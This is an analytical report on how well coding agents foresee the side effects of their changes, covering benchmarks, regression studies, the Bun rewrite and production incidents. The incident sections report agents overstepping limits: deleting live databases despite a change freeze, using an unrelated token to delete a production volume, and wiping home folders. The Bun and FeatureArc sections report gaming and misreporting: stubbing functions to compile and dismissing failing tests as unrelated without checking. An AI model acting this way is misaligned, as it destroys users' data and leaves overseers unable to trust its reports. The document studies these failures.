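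The researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini the names of the seed edits and a link to the old version of the project, and asked for the full name of every other piece of code that would have to change. They scored the answers by precision (the share of listed items that were right), recall (the share of right items that the model listed) and F1, which combines the two and is low if either is low. The median F1 was zero for both models. In the best quarter of cases, GPT-5's F1 was at least 22%, and this rose to 40% when the prompt also included the text of the seed edits. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 0% and 4%.

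The median of zero makes the models look worse than they are. They could read the code only through web search, one page at a time, which works less well than the local search that any coding agent has. An answer counted only if the full name matched exactly. The correct answers included only code that the developers had edited in the same change, so a model got no credit for naming unedited code whose behavior changed.

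In a later study, *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026), the same team of Stengg, Macho and Pinzger labeled 263 changes from 22 projects and combined static analysis with a language model. For the static analysis, a conventional program listed all the code connected to the seed edits. The language model then removed items from the list and added others. Static analysis alone had an average F1 of 14.6%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Flash raised this to 22.4% with one prompt and 29.1% with the work divided among three prompts. At 29.1%, about two-thirds of the items on the list were wrong, and about two-thirds of the affected code was missing.

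The models were cheap and couldn't open the repository, so a current agent with a search tool would probably do better, though the study didn't measure how much better. The predictions were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same prompt three times, GPT-5.4 Mini gave three identical lists for only 57 of the 263 changes, so an engineer who asked twice would usually get two different lists.

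*Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying side effects directly. Its system predicts which downstream services, libraries and data stores a change will break, and gives each one a probability. On synthetic systems not seen in training, it reached an F1 of 57.1%, against 43.1% for a method that flags everything the change could reach. An agent can use these probabilities in the decisions discussed earlier, to choose between two versions of a change or to judge whether another test run is worthwhile. The main open question is whether the method works on real systems, where the connections are messier and nobody has a complete list of them.

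### Keeping a map of the codebase

An agent that works on a large project reads a small part of it at a time and has to remember how the parts connect. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested this ability on three generated Python projects of 27 to 30 files. An agent could take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every three actions, it had to write down which files it thought depended on which others, and how.

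About two-thirds of the connections were ordinary import statements, which a simple program can find. The others were harder to find. Some existed only because a configuration file listed modules for the program to load when it starts, so no line of code in one module mentioned the other. These resemble, on a small scale, the hidden dependencies that cause trouble in production, except that here the files contained the evidence.

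GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both found every one of these configuration-based connections. Their final maps had F1 scores of 67.6% and 66.4%. A simple rule-based program that read the configuration first and then followed imports scored 57.7%, and one that opened files at random scored 53.8%. The four Gemini models scored between 14.7% and 47.0%. In Claude's map, 98% of the connections were real, but the map contained only half of those that existed. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked models which files a test would run. The models named mostly correct files but left many out. When predicting side effects, missing connections are a worse error than false ones, because the agent can't tell from its map that they are missing.

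Some models also lost correct connections they had already found. Gemini 2.5 Pro built a reasonable map and then dropped 12 correct connections in a single update. Gemini 3 Flash tended to list only the last few files it had looked at. Model size alone doesn't explain these losses, because the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost a correct connection. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 14 points higher when its earlier maps were kept in the prompt than when it was asked for a map only at the end, but keeping earlier maps did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash find more dependencies.

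Models did not always score higher when given more to read. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 67.6% to 45.7% when it received all the files at once, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 46.9% to 69.6%.

I would treat the rankings with caution. Sapunov labels the results preliminary, and each model had only one run per project. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Every model scored zero on finding the projects' design rules until Sapunov added definitions and examples, after which Claude reached 78%. In *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, a commentary on the benchmark, Sapunov notes that real codebases are 10 to 100 times larger than the test projects. Sapunov has not yet run the stage of the test that bears most directly on side effects, in which the code changes and the agent must correct its map.

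### Imagining the result of a command

Agents run commands as well as edit code, and in principle they could predict a command's result before running it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained for this purpose. The models take the history of an agent's session and its next action, and predict the reply that the terminal, coding tool or website would give. The team trained them on more than 10 million recorded sessions.

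A language model graded the predictions against the real replies on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 without this special training. On terminal sessions, Qwen-AgentWorld's lead over GPT-5.4 was larger, at 57.7 to 53.7. The predictions were good on format and consistency, and weakest on facts. Unlike CWM's training on traces, Qwen-AgentWorld's training also improved the models' performance as agents on several benchmarks, according to the Qwen Team.

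The grading rules require a simulator's prediction to match exactly when a command's result follows from what the agent has already done. If the result depends on something that was there beforehand, such as an installed version or the contents of an existing file, the prediction only needs to be plausible, because no simulator could determine the real value. This is a fair way to grade a simulator, but a simulated configuration file could pass with the wrong settings, and in production, whether a command is safe may depend on those settings.

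*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether predicting the result of an action helps an agent choose better. The experiment used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model rated four possible actions, and a planning program worked out which was best. Only the note that the model read beside each action varied. The note was either the model's own prediction of what would happen, the true result, or neutral placebo text of the same length.

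| Note beside each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Placebo text | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models' own predictions helped no more than the placebo did. The notes did affect the models' choices, since true results helped and deliberately reversed results lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 9.8 points, but the predictions contained nothing new. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The two larger models were better at recognizing impossible actions, but mostly in cases where they would have avoided the action anyway. True results helped most, by 18 to 21 points, when the best move was to look somewhere the agent had not yet looked, but the models' own predictions made little difference in those cases.

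Imagining results did help over whole games. Qwen's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as with true results (88.8%), even though two-thirds of the objects it predicted were not there. Chen and Chen argue that each prediction restated information the model already had about an action just when it had to choose. With a note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier, the success rate was 87.3%. The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Its own predictions raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it reached 77.6% when it took its first choice of action without rating alternatives.

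This was a simulated household with fixed rules, small open models and a single step of lookahead, so the numbers say little about how a leading coding agent would do. The reasoning behind the result seems likely to carry over, though. If an agent at the shop imagines dropping `tax_code`, it might recall a note about finance that it read an hour ago, and that would be valuable. It would still need outside information to learn of the billing job. Such information can even come from another model that knows more. (Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points when it read Qwen's predictions instead of its own.)

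Agents may also fail to use a good simulator when they have one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents tended not to call a simulator even when it would have helped, and that larger or more capable models were less likely to call it. When agents did call it, they often considered only one possible future or rejected the simulated result in favor of their own confident reasoning.

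### Effects outside the supplied code

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers decided in advance which code mattered and gave the model access to it. Bogomolov and Zharov went furthest by running each test first, recording which functions it used, and putting all of those functions in the prompt. An agent about to make a change has no such recording, because the changed code has not run yet. Their results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what these models could do with the same prompt but less help choosing the code.

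The tests also leave out whole categories of effects. Both studies by Stengg and colleagues exclude test files and configuration files, although configuration is among the most common triggers of real outages. Bogomolov and Zharov list building, deployment and concurrency (several processes running at once) as areas that still need tests. The race between AWS's Enactors was a concurrency fault, and Cloudflare's oversized file depended on live permissions, so none of these benchmarks would have included either failure.

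The tests also give little credit for recognizing what can't be known. In the GPT-5 experiment, the prompt instructed the model to list whatever was most likely if it was unsure, and not to ask for clarification. An agent would have scored zero there for answering that the code could not settle the question, even though that is the right answer for the shop's `tax_code` column. Sapunov's maps have a place for unexplored areas, but the main score counts only the connections.

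## How often do coding agents break what already worked?

In the previous section's tests, models had to state what code would do. Other benchmarks run a project's tests after an agent changes the project, which shows whether the change broke anything but not whether the agent expected it to.

### How a benchmark detects a regression

Suppose the online shop reads prices with this function, which deletes commas before turning the text into a number:

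```
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

A supplier's catalogue lists a laptop at "1,299", and the function correctly returns 1299. Then a German colleague enters a price as "12,50", meaning twelve and a half, and the shop lists the item at 1,250. An agent gets the bug report and changes the last line so that the comma becomes a decimal point:

```
    return float(text.replace(",", "."))
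```

Now "12,50" gives 12.5. But the next catalogue import reads "1,299" as 1.299, and the laptop goes on sale for about 1.30.

| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| "12,50" gives 12.5 | Fails | Passes |
| "8" gives 8 | Passes | Passes |
| "1,299" gives 1299 | Passes | Fails |

The test for "12,50" is a fail-to-pass test, which checks that the agent fixed the bug. The tests for "8" and "1,299" are pass-to-pass tests, which check that older behavior still works. Benchmark builders choose these tests by taking a past change from a real project and running the project's tests before and after the developers' patch. If a test passes both before and after that patch but fails after the agent's, the agent broke something it could have left intact.

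SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, accepts a patch only if both sets of tests pass. A patch that does nothing therefore scores zero, and so does one that fixes the German price but breaks the import. *TDAD* (2026) points out that the benchmark runs the pass-to-pass tests but its public rankings don't show those results separately.

### Single changes

The best models now have nearly perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified, so they rarely break anything that its tests cover. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 98% on tasks that take under 15 minutes and 97% on those that take up to an hour.

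Agents break more on harder projects. *TensorBench* (2026) tests agents on a framework for the array arithmetic behind machine learning and measures the share of patches that break at least one existing test. That share fell from 27.1% for Claude 4.6 to 16.1% for Claude 4.7. Each version of OpenAI's Codex completed more tasks than the one before, but the share of its patches that broke tests rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in 5.4, before falling to 23.6% in 5.5.

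*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studied bugs that need edits in several separate places. Of 396 attempted repairs by Qwen Code, 125 made things better, 230 made no difference, and 41 (10.4%) made things worse. Claude Code and Codex did much better.

Agents could catch many of these regressions by running the right existing tests. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that agents often ran existing tests but struggled to choose the relevant ones. In *TDAD*, giving agents a map of the tests that each change could affect reduced the share of tests they broke from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling agents to write tests first, without giving them the map, made regressions more common.

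### Many changes in a row

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed projects through longer stretches of development. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims for a version on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded sets of changes) later. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a "programmer" agent edits the code, and the benchmark runs the tests again. Only two of the 20 models, both versions of Claude Opus, completed more than half of the tasks without ever breaking a passing test. Most models did so in less than a quarter.

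That result sounds worse than it is, because a 7% risk of a break in each round would leave only about 23% of 20-round tasks without a break. The prompts also forbade both agents to run tests. The programmer could read the existing tests but had to predict whether the edit would break them, so SWE-CI partly tests how well an agent can predict the results of running code.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, let agents run anything and tested newer models. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, with the code as the previous request left it. After each request, a separate program runs hidden tests for everything requested so far, but the agent never sees the results.

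| Model | Everything works at the end | Nothing ever missed or broken | Broke a passing test at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

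Claude Opus 5, which solves nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, broke something in more than a quarter of its chains. The rate of such breakage almost halved between Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, and Opus 5.5, released that September.

The risk per request is small. The ten models' first attempts broke a previously passing test in about 1,400 of 55,545 requests, or one in forty. At that rate, if requests were independent, about 40% of 20-request chains would include at least one break. The observed average was 35%.

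Most of the regressions that Cuadron and Gupta classified (1,111 of 1,251) broke tests for a feature that the agent had added earlier in the same chain. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators (wrappers that modify a function) stackable. It searched the project's history for anything that might depend on their current behavior and found that they were "only just added in the latest commit". It concluded from this that there was no earlier behavior to preserve, and its redesign broke two tests from request 8.

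The true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. When a second model reran doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much rarer regressions in *FeatureArc*. They had ten agents build 73 features in four programming languages, each in stages and in one continuous session. Of the runs that ended with the whole feature working, 3.3% had broken behavior that existed before the feature. In 7.3% of the runs where every stage passed its fail-to-pass tests, part of the feature no longer worked at the end.

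Task length probably explains much of the gap between the two benchmarks. A FeatureArc task has 3.6 stages on average, and at a rate of one break per forty requests, about 9% of such tasks would contain a break. The FeatureArc agents could also still see their earlier conversation. Both percentages exclude runs that failed in other ways, and across all runs, 11.1% ended with older behavior broken.

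In FeatureArc, errors that the agent never noticed did more damage than regressions. Agents got the new behavior right in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage, but in only 22.6% of stages that followed a failed one. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested whether agents' code is harder to build on. They gave agents the same task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. The disadvantage disappeared when that code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the new task. But two-thirds of the agents' own starting points failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks that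 began from this failing code ended with every test passing. Some of those tests covered earlier tasks that the agent had never completed, so not all the failures are regressions. The changes were small, and the developers' patches had a median length of 17 lines.

### What a passing test suite can miss

All these rates cover only behavior that somebody tested. If the shop had no test for "1,299", the agent's patch would count as a complete success.

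Researchers have checked this by running accepted work against more or better tests. In FeatureArc, 273 runs passed the tests for their last stage, but 69 of them (25%) failed when Wang and colleagues ran the tests for the whole feature. EvalPlus, which Chen and colleagues cite, added tests to two older benchmarks of short functions and showed that the original scores had systematically overstated how well models performed. SWE-ABS, a 2026 project cited in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), strengthened a benchmark's tests adversarially and also found inflated success rates. For Cognition's benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, open-source maintainers defined what they would accept into their projects. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says its grading has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's.

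When an agent's own tests pass, its code is only slightly more likely to pass hidden tests. In BOBA, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. In FeatureArc, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. This is probably because an agent that misreads a request writes the same misreading into its tests. For example, an agent that treats every comma as a decimal point will test "12,50" but won't think to test "1,299", where the comma separates thousands.

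Agents also dismiss test failures. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests failing, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated or already existed. The agent had checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

Having many tests does not guarantee that breakages will be caught. Speedscale's *AI Coding Agents Break What Works* recounts how the developer Avishek Sen Gupta built a program with Claude Code and accumulated about 8,400 passing tests. An audit then found dozens that did not check what they were supposed to. One test accepted either of two instructions in the output, one of which appears in almost every program.

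Some effects appear only in other repositories. Speedscale describes one from its own systems, which exchange messages in a format that identifies each field by number. An agent replaced field 2, a true-or-false value called `enabled`, with a text value called `role`. The code compiled and the service's own tests passed. In production, one program sent text in a field that another still read as true or false, and every call from the company's dashboard to that interface produced errors. Speedscale sells a tool for catching such mistakes, so it has a reason to publicize them, but the mechanism is the same as in the shop's billing job. The benchmarks above test one repository at a time, so they would have recorded this change as a success.

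### The Bun port

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs, tests and bundles JavaScript, would be the riskiest change in this section if risk depended only on size. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. He monitored up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and the final change added about a million lines.

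Several checks applied before the merge:

1. For each file, one Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for ways in which it was wrong or differed from the original.
2. The Rust compiler rejected whole classes of memory errors. At one point it listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through.
3. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old and new versions. On Linux it has more than 60,000 tests, which make about 1.4 million individual checks.
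4. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, without skipping or deleting any tests.

Early on, some of the agents ran Git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes in a folder they shared with the others, and Sumner had to ban those commands. When the goal was to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs, which compile but would fail any test that needs the function to do something.

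It is hard to say how much the reviewing agents contributed. In BOBA, models were poor at judging finished code. Lenient models accepted 77–95% of wrong implementations, and strict ones rejected 41–58% of correct ones. Bun's reviewers had an easier job because they could compare each translated file with the original, which defined the correct behavior. Sumner shows several serious memory bugs that they caught.

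By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the expression inside an assertion (a check that some condition holds), but the Rust version that the agents chose runs it only in debug builds. One such expression added a file to the list of files that Bun reloads when a developer edits them, so reloading broke in release builds for some projects.

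Another regression, like Cloudflare's outage, involved a size limit. An agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original code used a calculated value, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun's tests passed, but some real projects exceeded the limit and crashed.

The count of 19 includes only regressions that people had noticed and reported, and in July the Rust version was still a preview. It already had many users, though, because Claude Code had run on it since June. Willison (2026), a developer, found the matching version number inside an installed copy. Ordinary changes continued to cause regressions after the port. According to Bun's notes for version 1.4.2, a change in 1.4.1 made the bundler give two variables in the same block the same name, so programs using the web framework Elysia would not load. It is unclear from the notes whether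 an agent wrote that change.

### Size of the change, or visibility of its effects?

The Bun port caused fewer regressions than expected for its size, while Pan and colleagues' 17-line tasks caused more. The difference is that Bun's agents could run tests for most of what they might break and see the results. In the BOBA and FeatureArc experiments, the tests that mattered were hidden, and in SWE-CI the agents could not run any tests.

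The Bun port is weak evidence on its own. It is one project, run by the person who knew the code best, and people rarely write up rewrites that fail. A port is also unusually easy to check because the software's behavior should stay the same, so any newly failing test points to a mistake. Most other changes are meant to alter some behavior, and somebody has to decide which.

BOBA provides better evidence because Cuadron and Gupta kept the requests the same and varied what the agent could learn. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. The share of chains that worked at the end rose by 1 to 22 points, depending on the model. But the share in which the agent broke a passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because the agent was repairing code without knowing what was wrong. In a related experiment with two models, naming the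 failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

Size still matters, because a larger change has more effects that can go wrong. As an invented example, suppose a port has 100,000 effects, the agent gets 1% of them wrong, and tests catch 98% of the errors. Of the 1,000 errors, 20 survive. Now suppose a small change has 20 effects, the agent again gets 1% wrong, and no test covers any of them. Nearly one in five such changes leaves an error, and a hundred of them leave about 20 errors, as many as the port, with only a fiftieth as many effects. Removing the shop's `tax_code` column is this kind of small change, because it takes one line and no test in the repository covers the billing job.

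## What did agents fail to see in known production incidents?

The benchmarks in the previous section run on copies of projects that no customer uses, but agents have made similar mistakes on live systems. Since July 2025, the people affected have described several cases in enough detail to examine what the agent could see, what it assumed, what was true, and what check would have shown the difference.

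An agent's assumptions are the hardest thing to establish. Logs record what the agent did, so they usually show only that it acted as if something were true. Most of the accounts also come from people with a stake in how the incident is described, such as a product to protect or a possible legal claim.

### Live data treated as test data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out an AI agent from Replit that builds applications from users' descriptions. Fortune reports that the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. A freeze on all changes was in force, and the agent had been told not to proceed without approval. It later mentioned database queries that had returned empty results. An empty result can mean that a table has no rows or that the query searched the wrong place, and the public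 accounts don't show which interpretation the agent acted on.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. Before then, an agent working on the development version of an application could apparently change live users' data.

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials did not match. It searched for another credential and found an API token, a string of characters that authorizes requests, in a file unrelated to the task. Although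 nobody had asked it to delete anything, it used the token to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete a volume (a virtual disk). The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, with no mention of staging or production. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

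Tests can lead to the same confusion. Integration tests, which check that a program works together with its database, often empty the tables first so that every run starts from a known state. In July 2026 the developer Bruno Lemos reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had wiped a live database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Such tests contain the same commands whichever database they run on, and typically a single connection setting determines whether they empty a test database or a live one.

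### Records that were out of date

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, lost all its live infrastructure on 26 February 2026, shortly after moving to a new computer. He gives a first-hand account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He managed the site with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a configuration. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. The evening went as follows:

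1. Grigorev asked Claude Code to add a new website to the existing Terraform setup. The state file was still on the old computer, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as missing and began to create it again.
2. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources and stopped the run. Some duplicates already existed, and he told the agent to find and delete only those.
3. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the live course site, replaced the current one.
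4. The agent had trouble with its deletions and announced that it would use `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources. This sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it run.

The command deleted the database, servers and network behind the site, along with two and a half years of students' work. The agent's stated reason applied to the live site as well as the duplicates, so it didn't justify expecting the command to delete only the duplicates. The state file, which the agent had just unpacked, would have shown what the command would delete.

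The agent had earlier tried to talk Grigorev out of putting both sites in one Terraform setup, which he wanted to do to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. It had in effect warned him of the general danger, but it later failed to recognize a specific instance of it.

A cleanup script that Codex wrote for another developer also relied on a list. According to dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss*, the script was meant to compare the files in a storage bucket with the references in a database and delete unnecessary files. It deleted all but 34 kilobytes of the 3 terabytes, although the developer later got the data back. A script like this treats the list as complete, so if the database returns too few references or returns them in an unexpected format, the script deletes files that people need.

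Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC. Amazon acknowledges that one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool. An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

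Either the tool or the engineer must have treated the wiki as current. Amazon does not say what the page was about or which incident followed from it, so its account does not establish that the wiki caused the six-hour failure. The company also says its systems let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. No agent made the change, but an agent with permission to act could have followed the same page without anyone reading the advice first.

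Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to Amazon's outages more generally. An internal document for that week's operations meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the newspaper has corrected some of its initial claims.

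These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Amazon's denial covers a few outages within one week, whereas the deleted reference concerned several months. A change made on an AI tool's advice is also arguably "GenAI-assisted" even if an engineer wrote every line. The deletion is weak evidence either way, because the reference could have been removed for being wrong or for being embarrassing.

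CNBC also obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Roytburg takes this to mean more scrutiny of AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it added approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts could be right if the friction applies to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

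### A variable that pointed to the wrong folder

On 10 July 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job) got the value of `$HOME` wrong during a cleanup and ran a command to delete Shumer's home folder.

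On Macs and Linux machines, the variable `HOME` holds the location of the user's personal folder, and the terminal replaces `$HOME` in a command with that location. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, explained that the model tries to override `HOME` to define a temporary directory and then deletes `$HOME` itself by mistake. Programmers sometimes redirect the variable in this way to keep a test from touching the user's real settings. An invented example shows how it can go wrong:

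```
HOME=/tmp/trial ./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only for the test run. By the second line, `HOME` has its original value again, so the cleanup deletes the user's own files instead of `/tmp/trial`. The agent could have found this out by printing `HOME`, which would have shown the real folder.

OpenAI calls this an honest mistake, which seems accurate. Deleting its own temporary files is an ordinary part of an agent's work, and the harm came about because the agent was wrong about what a name referred to. Most of the deletions happened when users had given the agent full access, without a sandbox or the automatic review that screens risky commands.

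The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases and promised a post-mortem. The accounts of what OpenAI then changed are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's digest of press coverage, reports that Codex now checks the target of a deletion before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables and trained the models to avoid destructive behavior.

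Other developers' models have made similar errors. Willison (2025) quotes a case from the previous December in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. Its delete command listed three project folders and then `~/`, the user's home folder. Nothing about the running system was hidden, and anyone who read the command carefully before it ran could have predicted the result.

### Did Kiro choose to delete a live environment?

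Less is public about the outage of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. It went down in mid-December 2025 in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes what four people told the Financial Times. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

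Amazon blames a user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customer asked about it.

A misconfigured role explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why deletion looked like a good idea. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor specifically denies that Kiro chose to delete it, and neither account describes the original task or what the agent could see. Rebuilding from scratch is a common way to repair a test environment, so Kiro may have treated a live one as equally easy to replace, but this is a guess. The engineers' part is also unclear. Amazon points out that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, so someone may have approved the deletion without seeing the danger either.

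Several Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, which involved another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". According to The Decoder, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The company went further in its published statement, calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". No public document establishes which account is correct.

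According to the Financial Times, the engineers in both incidents could make their changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the cause was user error. But companies also add reviews after purely human mistakes, so the new rule is consistent with either explanation.

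### Which checks would have shown the difference?

| Incident | A check that would probably have exposed the error | Could the agent have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Find out which database the connection leads to, and count its rows | Probably |
| PocketOS | Look up which environment the volume belongs to | Probably, with the token it had found |
| DataTalks.Club | Read the state file, or preview what `terraform destroy` would delete | Yes |
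| GPT-5.6 and home folders | Print `$HOME` before deleting it | Yes |
| Amazon's shop | Compare the wiki page with the current system | Unknown |
| AWS Cost Explorer | See whether customers were using the environment, and time a rebuild on a copy | Unknown |

In at least two of these incidents, and probably four, the agent could have learned the decisive fact by running one or two read-only commands. Better observability of the running system would not have helped in those cases, because the agent didn't look. In the shop example from the first section, by contrast, no file or test that the agent could read revealed the finance team's billing job.

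Such checks seem more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time, as Cook warned about accidents in general. An agent runs hundreds of commands and can't investigate every assumption behind each one. But few of those commands delete a disk or a database, and an agent could take a minute to check each one that does.

In two of the cases, the agent had reason to stop even without better predicting the side effects. Lemkin's agent had been told to change nothing, and Crane's agent was deleting something nobody had asked it to touch. Even if the deletion had affected only staging, it would have exceeded Crane's request. The PocketOS incident therefore seems to combine an overeager action with a mistaken belief, and fixing either one would have saved the database.

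### Why one command could do so much damage

An agent that is wrong about a volume does little harm if it has no permission to delete the volume. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and did not know that it could also delete production data. Crane complains in the post that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource.

Railway's account differs. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment. This token had the broadest scope, though Abdelwahab concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Crane thus seems to be wrong that tokens could not be narrower, but right about part of the problem, because the three types limit where a token works and the post mentions finer permissions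 only for third-party apps that act for a user. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to production could presumably have deleted the production volume.

Agents in the other cases also had excess permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer in the Kiro incident had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, lists a mode that skips permission requests among the causes of his outage. Shumer had given Codex full access to the Mac. People granted these permissions for convenience, or without knowing how much they allowed, and the agents then used them in ways nobody intended.

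Backups failed to limit the damage at first because they were tied to the data they were meant to protect. PocketOS's volume backups disappeared with the volume, as Railway had warned in its documentation, and Crane had to restart the service from a three-month-old copy. Grigorev could no longer see his automated snapshots once the database was gone. He had assumed they would survive and had never fully tested a restore.

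In both cases the provider had another copy. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it after 24 hours. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS waited two days. Tom's Hardware reports that the data was restored, "apparently in full".

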